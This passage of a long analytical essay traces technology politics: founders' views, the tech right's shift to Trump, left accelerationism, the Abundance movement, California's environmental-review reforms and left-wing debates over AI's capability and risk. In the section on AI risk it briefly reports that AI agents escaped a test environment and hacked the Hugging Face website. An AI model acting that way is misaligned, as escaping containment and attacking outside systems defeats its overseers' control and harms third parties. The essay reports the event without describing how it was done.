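To test whether self-interest explained the founders' dislike of regulation, the researchers asked some respondents whether Uber was right to raise fares when demand was high, and others whether florists were right to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's practice was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was, although presumably few of them had a financial interest in florists. Most Democratic voters thought the florists' practice was unfair.

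Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford students. Computer science students chose "redistribute only" about as often as founders did, and much more often than biology students. This suggests that people in the industry liked markets before they joined it. But the computer science students agreed with other Democrats on unions, so founders may turn against unions only once they have employees.

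Founders and Democrats could work together as long as the party's main fights were over taxes, health care and social issues. Most founders would have approved of Clinton's 1993 income tax increase on the highest earners and Obama's 2010 expansion of health insurance. Bills to strengthen unions kept failing. In 1994 a Senate filibuster stopped one that would have banned employers from permanently replacing strikers, and a 2009 bill to make it easier to form a union never reached a vote in the Senate. Companies kept control of the technology and the state taxed some of the gains, so founders rarely had to choose between their party and their businesses.

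Unions gained much less from this than the industry did. They kept supporting Democrats, partly because Republicans offered them even less, but they had no say over how technology companies treated their workers.

The survey is less helpful on what came next, because most respondents had built fairly modest companies and the sample did not cover venture capitalists as a group. The researchers expected founders to stay in the party and fight over regulation there, but some of the richest people in the industry left. In the Crooked Timber essay *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra used the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for this choice between influencing a party from inside ("voice") and leaving it ("exit").

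### The break

Relations worsened after Trump's victory in 2016. Many Democrats blamed Facebook for spreading false stories and Russian propaganda. In 2018 they learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Joe Biden called for the repeal of Section 230 in January 2020. Trump wanted to repeal it too, but he thought websites removed too much content, while Democrats mostly thought they removed too little.

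Companies were also arguing with their own staff. Weber (2026), in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, recalls that the industry of the 1990s was equal parts liberal and libertarian. In the 2010s young employees took up progressive causes, and companies short of talent gave in to many of their demands. Some executives resented this, and the pandemic made the quarrels worse.

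In 2019 California's Democratic legislature passed a law that would have made many Uber and Lyft drivers employees. The companies and their allies spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, which voters approved in 2020. In the founders' survey three years earlier, 70 per cent of founders had opposed regulating Uber like a taxi firm, while most Democrats had not.

President Biden chose Lina Khan, a critic of large technology companies, to lead the Federal Trade Commission. The antitrust campaign against these companies had begun in the last months of Trump's first term, when the government sued Google and Facebook, so Biden gets too much of the credit or blame for it. His officials continued those cases and brought new ones against Amazon and Apple. They also examined mergers more strictly, which worried even investors who disliked the largest companies, because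 many investors in a start-up get their money back when a larger company buys it.

Democrats were divided over antitrust enforcement. Short finds that stronger support for Democrats goes with stronger support for enforcement in most states, but with more opposition to it in the states with the most high-technology business.

Cryptocurrencies caused another fight. In 2023 Biden's financial regulators sued Coinbase, a large American exchange, arguing that many of the tokens it traded were securities that had to be registered. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had raised more than $7 billion to invest in crypto.

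Biden also proposed a minimum tax of 25 per cent on people worth over $100 million that would count gains on unsold assets. A founder whose publicly traded shares rose by $40 million could owe up to $10 million on the gain. Existing law taxed such gains only after a sale. People whose wealth was mostly in private companies could postpone the tax in return for a charge. Congress never passed the plan, but Andreessen and Horowitz gave it as one of their main reasons for backing Trump in July 2024. The founders who favoured higher taxes in 2017 had been asked about people with high annual incomes. Because much of a founder's wealth is in shares, Biden's tax would have cost some of them far more than a higher income tax.

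Trump promised these investors specific things. He embraced crypto and said he would limit the regulation of AI, according to a Washington Post analysis that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Some of them also gave reasons unrelated to their portfolios, such as crime in San Francisco and online censorship. Those reasons are hard to weigh because the same people stood to gain a great deal from Trump's policies.

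### Owners and employees

Most industry workers did not follow them. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* and a longer version in the Starkville Daily News give figures for donations to the two 2024 campaigns from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money.

| Company | To Kamala Harris | To Donald Trump | Harris's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $2,160,000 | about $55,000 | 98% |
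| Microsoft | $1,100,000 | $88,000 | 93% |
| Amazon | $1,000,000 | $116,000 | 90% |
| Apple | $861,000 | $44,000 | 95% |
| Meta (Facebook) | $835,000 | $25,000 | 97% |

The figures include donations from owners and family members as well as staff. But federal law let one person give a candidate only $3,300 per election, so a few rich donors cannot account for the figures. Semafor's *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics* reports that workers gave overwhelmingly to Democrats even at Musk's companies X, Tesla and SpaceX.

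Musk himself had by then spent more than $75 million on electing Trump and other Republicans. Most of that money went to super PACs, independent campaign funds that can accept unlimited donations. The donors in the table gave Harris about $6 million in total, so one owner had spent more than twelve times as much as they did.

The owners were divided too. Reed Hastings of Netflix and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn each gave $7 million to support Harris, and more than 700 venture capitalists endorsed her. Venture capitalists had always been more politically mixed than the region around them, according to ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation*, so the division in 2024 was partly an old disagreement made public.

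Some of the executives at Trump's inauguration in January 2025 may have been protecting themselves. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg began praising Trump after Trump threatened to put him in prison. Silicon Valley's voters moved less than its leaders. Santa Clara County, which covers most of the valley, swung eight points towards Trump, the same as California as a whole, but still voted for Harris by 68 to 28 per cent.

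Democrats therefore kept most of the industry's votes and small donations, but lost some of the people who decide what it builds. The employees who still support the party have little power over those decisions, since few belong to a union. In 2017 Google's chief executive and one of its founders joined staff in a walkout against Trump's immigration restrictions. When thousands marched against Trump in San Jose in April 2025, Riccardi saw no executives, and one marcher who worked in technology would not give his full name.

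### Investors and social conservatives on the right

The investors who moved to Trump joined a party that had spent years accusing their industry of silencing conservatives and harming children. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance between technology and the family. She argued that technology could help parents work from home and make education cheaper, and that AI could give every child a patient tutor.

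By the summer of 2026 the alliance was dead, according to *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in The New Atlantis sympathetic to social conservatives. It objects that access to abortion pills has expanded, online gambling has spread and the administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Its main complaint is about jobs. A Silicon Valley investor had told a meeting that AI would produce a flood of small businesses. When the writer asked him what kind, he said AI replacements for call centres. The writer could not see what a single mother who lost her call-centre job was supposed to do next, and found nobody in charge of AI policy willing to answer.

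The essay attributes the collapse to incompatible ideas of what a human being is. A simpler explanation is that investors and social conservatives had received different kinds of promises. Investors wanted particular decisions from government and soon got some of them. Regulators dropped the case against Coinbase within weeks of Trump's return to office, and in July 2025 he signed a law that set rules for some cryptocurrencies. Social conservatives had mostly received predictions about what technology might do for families, which no one was obliged to fulfill.

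Immigration divided the coalition even before Trump took office. In December 2024 Musk defended H-1B visas, and Steve Bannon attacked them as a way to replace American workers. Bannon's side did better, because in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications. In a 2024 interview quoted in an essay for the Illiberalism Studies Program, the investor Balaji Srinivasan had predicted that technology's supporters might find themselves on the "internationalist left" of the Republican Party after the election. Musk's break with Trump in June 2025 was over government spending and had little to do with religious conservatives.

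Both groups still had a place in the Republican coalition in 2026, so "dead" may be too strong, but they did not have equal power. Weber reports that by May of that year Andreessen Horowitz had become the country's largest political donor of the election cycle. Its founders had already changed parties once and could do so again, so Republicans had reason to keep them happy. Opponents of abortion had less leverage because they could hardly threaten to join the Democrats.

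## Left accelerationism and abundance: two attempts at a new pro-technology programme

The Democrats' alliance with Silicon Valley left companies to decide what to build. After the 2008 financial crisis, a few socialists in Britain wanted to keep the technology but take over that decision. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued for this in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. According to the Radical Philosophy essay *A Marxist heresy?*, a critic, Benjamin Noys, had coined the name "accelerationism" in 2010.

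### What the left accelerationists wanted

Williams and Srnicek complained that decades of free-market policy had not reduced people's work or stress, while companies fought over patents and produced "marginally better consumer gadgetry". They wanted socialists to take over the existing networks of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use. They also thought the left had to learn economic modelling, and they admired Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt to manage nationalised factories by telex. They criticised fellow activists as harshly as they criticised business, dismissing marches and local projects as "folk politics" that made people feel better but changed little.

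Their book *Inventing the Future* (2015) turned this into four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and an end to the idea that people must earn their living through hard work. The demands support one another. A basic income lets people refuse unpleasant jobs, so employers have to pay more for that work, which gives them a reason to automate it. A shorter week then shares out the work that remains.

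Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the left-wing outlet Novara Media, was more optimistic still. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) he argued that solar power, gene editing, cultured meat and eventually asteroid mining would make energy, food and materials almost as cheap as copying a computer file. Companies can't make much profit from something nearly free, so he expected them to keep it scarce artificially, for instance with patents. His practical programme was more moderate than the book's title suggests. He wanted free basic services, such as housing and transport, and local councils that bought from worker-owned firms.

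Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski took up the planning half of the argument in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Besides pointing to the size of Walmart's internal economy, they described how it shares sales data with suppliers. A factory that sees what customers buy each day is less likely to mistake one large order for a lasting rise in demand, and so make far too much, than one that sees only a shop's orders. They contrasted Walmart with Sears, an American retailer whose chairman split it into dozens of units that competed for money and advertising space. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, but it was also losing customers to Amazon and Walmart, so its collapse is weak evidence against internal markets. Phillips and Rozworski acknowledge that Walmart's planning is dictatorial and that socialists would have to make it democratic.

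### Labour under Corbyn

These ideas came closest to government in Britain, where the socialist Jeremy Corbyn led the Labour Party from 2015 to 2020. A 2017 report for John McDonnell, Corbyn's finance spokesman, argued that automation under private ownership would widen inequality and recommended more cooperatives and public ownership. In 2018 McDonnell proposed that every company with more than 250 employees transfer 1 per cent of its shares each year to a fund its workers controlled, until the fund held 10 per cent. Each worker could receive up to £500 a year in dividends, and the state would take the rest.

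In 2019 he promised to cut the average full-time week to 32 hours within ten years, with no loss of pay. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours each, and new machines reduce the work from 4,000 hours to 3,200. The employer can dismiss 20 people or put everyone on 32 hours. If everyone moves to 32 hours on the same weekly pay, hourly pay rises by a quarter and the wage bill doesn't fall. The employer then has no reason to buy the machines unless they also raise output or the law requires shorter hours. Labour set a ten-year timetable so that productivity growth could pay for the change gradually.

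The most widely noticed promise came during the election campaign that November, when Labour said it would nationalise the network arm of BT, the main telephone company, and give every home free full-fibre broadband by 2030. The party put the extra capital cost at about £15 billion, while BT's chief executive thought the whole policy would cost closer to £100 billion. Labour's manifesto also included a trial of basic income.

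It is hard to say how much of this came from the accelerationists. Think tanks and unions were also promoting shorter hours, and in 2018 the postal workers' union got Royal Mail to start reducing its 39-hour week as machines took over more of the parcel sorting. In the 2019 election, Labour won its fewest seats since 1935. Brexit and Corbyn's unpopularity had much more to do with the defeat than free broadband did, but the defeat still ended the technology policies. Keir Starmer, who succeeded Corbyn, left the share funds, the 32-hour week and free broadband out of his 2024 manifesto, and his government later adopted a plan to attract private investment in AI data centres.

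### Objections from other socialists

Ecological socialists doubt that socialists can simply take over existing technology. The philosopher Kohei Saito argues in *Marx in the Anthropocene* (2023) that companies develop technology partly to command workers and extract resources, and that much of it would be useless or harmful in a society with other aims. He also objects that the luxury Bastani promises depends on mining and energy production that do most of their damage in poorer countries. Asteroid mining would answer part of this objection, but nobody has done it commercially. Phillips thinks planned growth can be clean and that asking workers to consume less helps the right.

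Others objected to the word "accelerationism" itself. The Italian theorist Franco Berardi holds that acceleration only makes capital more powerful, a position that *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts with that of Williams and Srnicek. His objection is a little unfair to the manifesto, which distinguishes moving faster from changing direction. In *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), McKenzie Wark complained that the manifesto was rather old-fashioned.

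The harder problem was finding anyone to carry the programme out. Williams and Srnicek called for an "ecology of organisations" rather than naming one, with money from governments, unions or rich individuals. They wanted a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of free-market thinkers founded in 1947. But nearly everyone who works would gain from a shorter week, and Mancur Olson expected groups that large and scattered not to organise. Labour took up the ideas for a few years, though most of its new members had joined to oppose spending cuts. When Labour lost, no union or movement depended on the programme enough to keep campaigning for it.

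### Why *Abundance* blames procedure

The American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson wrote *Abundance* (2025) for people who already hold power in Democratic cities and states. They think liberals have spent fifty years helping people buy things while making those things harder to build. If a city has 100 flats and 110 families who want them, a rent subsidy for every family mostly raises rents, because the city still needs ten more flats.

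Klein and Thompson trace the shortage to the 1960s and 1970s, when governments were building motorways through neighbourhoods and polluting rivers. Reformers responded with environmental reviews, public hearings and rights to sue. Those tools slowed harmful projects, but they now also slow railways, solar farms and flats. Officials also attach other worthy goals to the projects that go ahead, a habit Klein calls "everything-bagel liberalism". For example, companies applying for the largest subsidies under the 2022 law on computer chips had to submit a childcare plan for their workers.

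Each requirement may be reasonable by itself, but if ten of them each add 3 per cent to a project's cost, the total rises by 34 per cent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). If ten separate bodies must approve the project and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, it has only a 60 per cent chance of going ahead.

The book's main example of failure is California's high-speed railway. In November 2008 voters approved $9.95 billion in bonds towards a line from San Francisco to Los Angeles, which the state expected to cost about $33 billion and open in 2020. Federal stimulus money followed. The federal government directed it to the Central Valley, partly because the air there was so polluted, so construction started far from both cities. A 2013 agreement with the building trades set a target of 30 per cent of working hours for people from poor areas. Builders had to negotiate with landowners, utilities and freight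 railways for each stretch, and opponents sued over the environmental reviews. The groundbreaking ceremony was in January 2015.

In 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom cut the immediate plan to a 171-mile section between Merced and Bakersfield. The rail authority did not finish the environmental reviews for the whole route to Los Angeles until June 2024. By then it expected the full line to cost between $88 billion and $128 billion, and the first section alone to cost about $35 billion, more than voters had been told the whole line would cost. Inflation up to 2024 accounts for only about $15 billion of the increase in the full line's expected cost.

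Funding gaps and rushed contracts also contributed. The 2008 bonds covered less than a third of the original price, and the state never secured the rest. California's auditor reported in 2018 that the authority had signed construction contracts before it owned the land or had moved the pipes and cables, which led to expensive changes. It had rushed to meet a deadline for federal grants. A better-funded agency with more in-house engineers might have followed the same rules at a lower cost. Klein and Thompson would accept much of this, since they want a stronger state as well as fewer procedures, but cutting environmental review would not have rescued the railway.

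### Is corporate power the larger obstacle?

Anti-monopoly progressives think Klein and Thompson's book blames the wrong people. Big landlords can use the same software to set rents, and in 2024 the Justice Department sued one supplier, RealPage, over this. Utilities have opposed long-distance power lines that would bring in cheaper electricity. Faster permits don't help if the applicant earns more by building less. Gyauch-Lewis (2025), in *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein*, warned that techno-optimism had always been part of Klein and Thompson's programme, and wanted Democrats to end their "marriage" to big technology companies.

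Unions have a narrower objection. The clause that guarantees their members' wages may be what Klein calls an added goal, and without it they may have no reason to support a public project. They are right to want the clause in writing, judging by the tests that applied to the coal and dock agreements.

Klein answered in June 2025 that abundance has its own account of power. He wrote that homeowners, unions and government agencies can block things too, and that a theory limited to corporations leaves them out. The book's best evidence is that the Austin area in Texas issued permits for about 18 homes per 1,000 residents in 2022, compared with about 2.5 in the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, although corporations are hardly weaker in Texas. This is a strong reply on housing, where local rules differ and the same kinds of company operate everywhere. It is weaker on electricity, where a utility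 may be both the builder and the main opponent. It also leaves open who keeps the profit from whatever gets built.

Critics have also examined the movement's backers. According to The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a $120 million philanthropic fund supports abundance work, with half of the money coming from Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement*, used leaked papers, including a fundraising pitch, to argue that Silicon Valley's elite was directing the project. Rich donors don't make the argument about railways false, but they do show that abundance found the funded think tanks and friendly politicians that Williams and Srnicek had called for without success, though so far it has few ordinary members.

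Supporters of degrowth, who want rich countries to produce and consume less, have a different objection. Resilience's *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (2026) argues that Klein and Thompson dismiss the idea without engaging with it.

### The Demand Progress poll

In May 2025 Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against corporate power, asked 1,200 registered voters to compare the two arguments (*Poll Results*, 2025). In the abundance message, the problem was "bottlenecks", often "well-intended regulations" that interest groups and community groups exploit to slow things down. In the populist message, the problem was that big corporations have "way too much power over our economy and our government" and use it to block investment and raise prices. Both messages included a promise of an economy that works better for working and middle-class Americans.

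| | All voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to back an abundance candidate | 43.5% | 32.6% | 40.6% | 58.8% |
| More likely to back a populist candidate | 55.6% | 72.5% | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| Agree most with abundance | 29.2% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 43.7% |
| Agree most with populism | 42.8% | 59.0% | 44.3% | 25.0% |

The journalist Jonathan Chait called the poll "literally worthless" because of its wording. Adam Jentleson, a Democratic strategist, pointed out that candidates talk about cutting "red tape" and not about bottlenecks. An opponent of abundance replied in Common Dreams' *Economic populism not neoliberal abundance is the best path to defeating Trumpism* that the book uses "bottleneck" more than a dozen times and "red tape" never. The count shows that the poll's wording was faithful to the book, but not that a politician would choose it. The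 poll's abundance message also asked people to "push back against" community groups, which few candidates would say in their campaign material.

Other critics objected to the choice itself. Senator Chris Murphy, an economic populist, asked why Democrats couldn't weaken corporations and fix bottlenecks at the same time, as Mahoning Matters (2025) reported. The pollsters had tested a short version of that combination. A promise to get money out of politics, break up monopolies and fight corruption made 81.6 per cent of voters more likely to support a candidate. A promise to reduce regulations that hold back government and business did so for 47.7 per cent, and the two together for 72.2 per cent. Adding deregulation lowered the populist message's score by 13 points among Democrats but only 2 among Republicans. The comparison was lopsided, though, because the populist message promised three popular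 things, while the deregulation message described a method without mentioning results such as houses or power lines.

Consumer Watchdog's *Breaking Through on Affordability Survey Memo* (2025) likewise found the red-tape message less appealing than a populist one. Yet when asked about types of Democrat, 40 per cent of respondents chose a "Get Things Done" Democrat and 36 per cent a "People Over Profits" Democrat, so labels evidently matter a good deal.

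Eric Levitz of Vox defended abundance differently, arguing that it is meant to help Democrats govern well, not win elections. Common Dreams pointed out that Thompson had claimed the opposite in print two months earlier. Still, Levitz has a point, because message tests can't rule out that voters may be bored by permitting reform but reward the party that lowers their rent.

### California's changes to environmental review

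California has gone further than any other Democratic state in trying this. Its Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) requires public agencies to study and reduce a project's harm to the environment, and lets almost anyone sue if they don't. Businesses have used it against competitors. The law firm Pillsbury says that a petrol station owner in San Jose sued to stop the station across the street from expanding, and that unions have sued to make developers hire union labour.

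In 2025 two Democratic legislators, Buffy Wicks and Scott Wiener, wrote bills to limit the law. Newsom added them to the state budget and threatened to hold up $300 billion of spending unless the bills passed. Pro-housing groups and developers supported them, but many environmental groups were opposed.

Construction unions were split over pay. An early version of the bill would have set a special minimum wage for workers on the exempted housing. The carpenters' union supported it because many of these sites employed non-union labour at low wages. The building trades council attacked it because the minimum was well below the union-level rates it had won in earlier housing laws. Legislators dropped the idea. In the final law, as Mondaq's *Major CEQA reforms limit review for housing and other projects* explains, labour standards apply only to buildings over 85 feet tall and to projects entirely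 for lower-income households. These were the projects where the trades' members were most likely to work.

Newsom signed both laws on June 30, 2025. One, AB 130, exempts most housing on sites within existing towns and cities. Under older exemptions, an opponent could argue that "unusual circumstances" made a particular site different and keep the builder in court for years. The new exemption rules out that argument, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. The other law, SB 131, exempts several more kinds of project, including "advanced manufacturing" plants.

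More than 30 legislators had objected to the breadth of that last exemption and obtained a promise to narrow it. In May 2026 a chemical tank overheated at an aerospace factory in Garden Grove, and officials told 50,000 people to leave their homes. A plant like that one could have skipped review under the new rules, according to *California lawmakers narrowed a controversial pollution loophole* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026). In August the legislature passed a bill that let fewer factories qualify and added protections for people living nearby. Environmental groups called it a workable compromise, and business groups said it still restricted too much.

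The California Chamber of Commerce had meanwhile sought further changes through a ballot measure, Proposition 45. It would have limited environmental reviews of "essential" projects to 365 business days and lawsuits over them to 270 days, and it covered water, broadband and transport as well as housing. Supporters spent $41 million and opponents $30 million. Voters rejected it in November 2026, by 55.7 to 44.3 per cent with about three quarters of the votes counted, as Reyes-Velarde (2026) reported in *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape*. The opposing coalition had more than 600 member groups, including unions and health workers, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026).

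Even the pro-housing movement split over Proposition 45. Wicks supported it, one Bay Area housing group campaigned against it, and the two largest organisations stayed neutral. Christopher (2026), in *Why are pro-housing groups split on Proposition 45?*, attributes the split to concern about sprawl. AB 130 had favoured building where homes already stood, whereas Proposition 45 would also have sped up construction of car-dependent suburbs and the motorways to serve them.

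The flats that AB 130 makes possible will take years to plan and build, so its early results are mostly political. AB 130 passed after it was limited to a kind of housing many environmentalists could accept and its best-organised union opponents were won over with concessions. Proposition 45, the broader reform that failed, offered unions little and had utilities and technology billionaires among its funders. The outcomes might have been different if voters had decided on AB 130 and legislators, under a governor's threat, had decided on Proposition 45. But both results fit the view that wanting to build faster is not enough to hold a coalition together.

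### What abundance writers say about AI

*Abundance* opens with a description of 2050 that a left accelerationist could have written. In it, AI has shortened the working week, and everyone shares the profits because the machines learned from humanity's common knowledge. The book explains in detail how to build more homes but says very little about how the profits would come to be shared.

Klein had been more worried two years earlier. In March 2023 he wrote that people would have to adapt to AI much faster or agree to slow its development, and that even doing both might not be enough. Thompson is generally enthusiastic about AI but has also written about its harms. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety and AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked the website Hugging Face, he devoted an essay to the dangers, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson,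 2026). He asked why AI companies were building something their own employees thought might destroy the world, and whether those employees were right.

Matthew Yglesias, a columnist long associated with the pro-housing movement, was firmer. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) took the risk of catastrophe seriously and wanted to prevent "a reckless sprint" towards AI that builds more powerful AI. He argued that the Anthropic researcher's resignation drew so much attention because most people assume anyone who really thought AI was dangerous would not be building it. But he doubted that every worried employee should quit.

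This alarmed some of abundance's allies on the right. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy. He works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, counts the institute as an abundance organisation.

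The organisers haven't settled the matter either. The New Republic reports that Inclusive Abundance lists AI among its five main policy areas, and that the movement's 2025 conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing. One of the speakers was Dean Ball, who wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan. But the conference's host, Marshall Kosloff, recalled that when someone asked for the abundance line on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." Staying out will be difficult, because opponents of data centres use the same hearings and lawsuits that abundance writers want to limit.

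## What left-wing writers and voters say about AI

Abundance writers disagree about how dangerous AI is, but few doubt that it works. Many writers further to the left do doubt it, and in 2026 they argued over whether that doubt was sensible. Kagan-Kans started the argument in February with his essay in Transformer, a newsletter about AI. Meanwhile, Democratic voters were growing more worried about AI, often for reasons that assume it works.

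### The autocomplete charge

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Kagan-Kans accuses left-wing intellectuals of treating this as proof that such programs can't do much. A writer in The Nation compared a chatbot's knowledge to a calculator's. Another, in The New York Review of Books, called chatbots plagiarists that rearrange fragments of earlier writing. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", after the phone feature that guesses the rest of a message. Kagan-Kans likens this argument to the old conservative point that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which is correct but doesn't show how much heat the gas traps.

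He traces the idea to the linguist Emily Bender. In 2021 she and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together by probability without knowing what the words refer to. She argues that people connect words to things in the world, which a program that learns only from text cannot do. Such training, she writes, "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", so making a model larger would not bring it any closer to learning meaning.

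In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con that enriches the people selling it. They expect it to make most people's jobs worse rather than replace them. Bender accepts that some narrow uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers, are worthwhile.

Some left-wing critics accuse bosses of replacing workers with AI and also say that AI can't do the work. Both claims can be true, though Kagan-Kans finds the combination bizarre. An employer can dismiss people because it wrongly believes software can do their jobs, leaving customers and the remaining staff to put up with the results. The critics would have more trouble explaining an employer that replaced its staff with AI, kept its customers and made money for years.

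He is more sympathetic to the reasons for the doubt. Technology investors had just spent a decade promoting cryptocurrencies, and the socialist writer Matt Bruenig told him these seem useless for producing anything. The heads of AI companies are hard to believe because they say their products might destroy the world but keep building them. Researchers who expected rapid progress also tended to leave universities for companies, which had the computers they needed, so people who trust academics more than companies heard mostly from the sceptics who had stayed.

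His evidence is a set of quotations he picked himself, so it can't show how common the autocomplete view is. He also acknowledges major exceptions, including Bernie Sanders, Bruenig and Aaron Bastani, and thinks left-wing politicians are ahead of the intellectuals. He gives few figures, but to illustrate the practical disadvantage of avoiding AI, he cites a survey by the political consultants' trade association in which 44 per cent of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic ones.

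### Three replies from the left

Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, answered within about a week in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that most Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, and that local coalitions have often stopped data centres. Bills to regulate AI have found majority support in New York, Colorado and California. The public supported the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant credits much of this to unions, environmental groups and left-wing artists who objected early to companies training models on their work. He attributes some of it to AI executives repeatedly announcing that they intend to automate everyone's job.

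Merchant and Kagan-Kans are largely writing about different people. A magazine essayist can be wrong about language models while a screenwriters' union bargains over them effectively. But nearly all of Merchant's examples show people stopping or restricting something. The screenwriters came closest to a bargain like the longshoremen's, because their 2023 contract lets writers use AI with the studio's consent but forbids the studio to require it. Even they were protecting an existing craft and had no plan for what else the technology might do.

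In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sided with the critics. She argued that for political purposes it "doesn't really matter" whether AI is as capable as advertised, because it is already changing society. She thinks the left has gained ground mainly because the industry behaves so badly. In her view, progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She also thinks it is hard for people to tell a moving story about a technology they have called fake, and complains that groups like hers have less money than the right or the AI safety organisations.

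Bracy is right that a law against secret monitoring of workers is worth having whether or not AI soon outperforms them. But other decisions depend on a forecast. A state that expects to lose 2 per cent of its office jobs needs some retraining courses, while one that expects to lose 30 per cent may need a different tax system. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics*, a column from May, makes the related complaint that the left's alternatives exist "mostly as signalling". The columnist did not expect a developed left-wing programme until AI had changed the economy much more than it has so far.

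By September the argument had moved from whether AI works to whether it is dangerous. Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The British socialist Richard Seymour called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Many on the left call such warnings criti-hype, a word the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. A writer in The Nation (2026) had made much the same argument against Sanders in July, accusing him of responding to stories the industry tells about itself. The writer preferred Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who concentrates on deepfakes, chatbots' effects on mental health, and the damage if the AI bubble bursts.

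Leigh Phillips, co-author of *The People's Republic of Walmart*, thinks the hype and the danger of AI are both real. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, admits that past predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, did not come true. But he uses the story of the boy who cried wolf to argue that a real danger can follow false alarms. He also lists people who warn about AI but have none to sell, including the governor of the Bank of England, staff at the British government's AI Security Institute and independent academics.

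That list of worried people is a good answer to Seymour, whose argument depends on the speakers' motives, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. The left-wing editor Nathan Robinson had asked a more useful question, how exactly an AI would kill everyone, and the list can't answer that either.

### Is it only autocomplete?

The autocomplete claim combines a description of how language models work, a prediction about what they will never do and a theory of what meaning is. The description is accurate for the first stage of training but leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Companies may judge an answer by whether people prefer it or whether it solves the problem.

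The prediction has failed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. No one had proved the conjecture, so Claude had no earlier proof to rearrange. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

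The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Text that only sounds right would not pass this check. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the proof would contain about 17 errors on average, and the chance that it had none would be about one in 24 million.

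Mathematics does suit AI unusually well, because a computer can reject a bad step and the model can try again. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. Chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) described a test of seven chatbots in which 14 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Critics who say that models make things up are still correct, but those who said that models could only repeat what people had already written were wrong, as was the n+1 essay that predicted progress would stall in late 2025.

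The proof does not refute Bender's theory of meaning, because she holds that nothing a program does could show that it understands if it learned only from text. But the theory then predicts very little about jobs. If a program can prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it, a program might also do an accountant's work without understanding it, and the accountant's employer may not care.

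### Objections that do not depend on the autocomplete claim

Many left-wing objections to AI don't depend on the claim that it is just autocomplete. Merchant told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that he would not call AI useless and that it can plainly write code. Kelly Hayes, who hosts a podcast about organising, opened an episode with him, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, by suggesting that a technology can transform society even if it performs poorly. The table shows how each of the main objections would change if AI worked badly or well.

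| Objection | If AI works badly | If AI works well |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | Employers cut staff by mistake, and those who remain correct the errors | Employers can cut more staff and never rehire them |
| Private ownership | Investors lose money, and a crash hurts other people too | A few companies may keep most of the gains |
| Training on writing and art without permission | Authors and artists go unpaid | They go unpaid and compete with the product |
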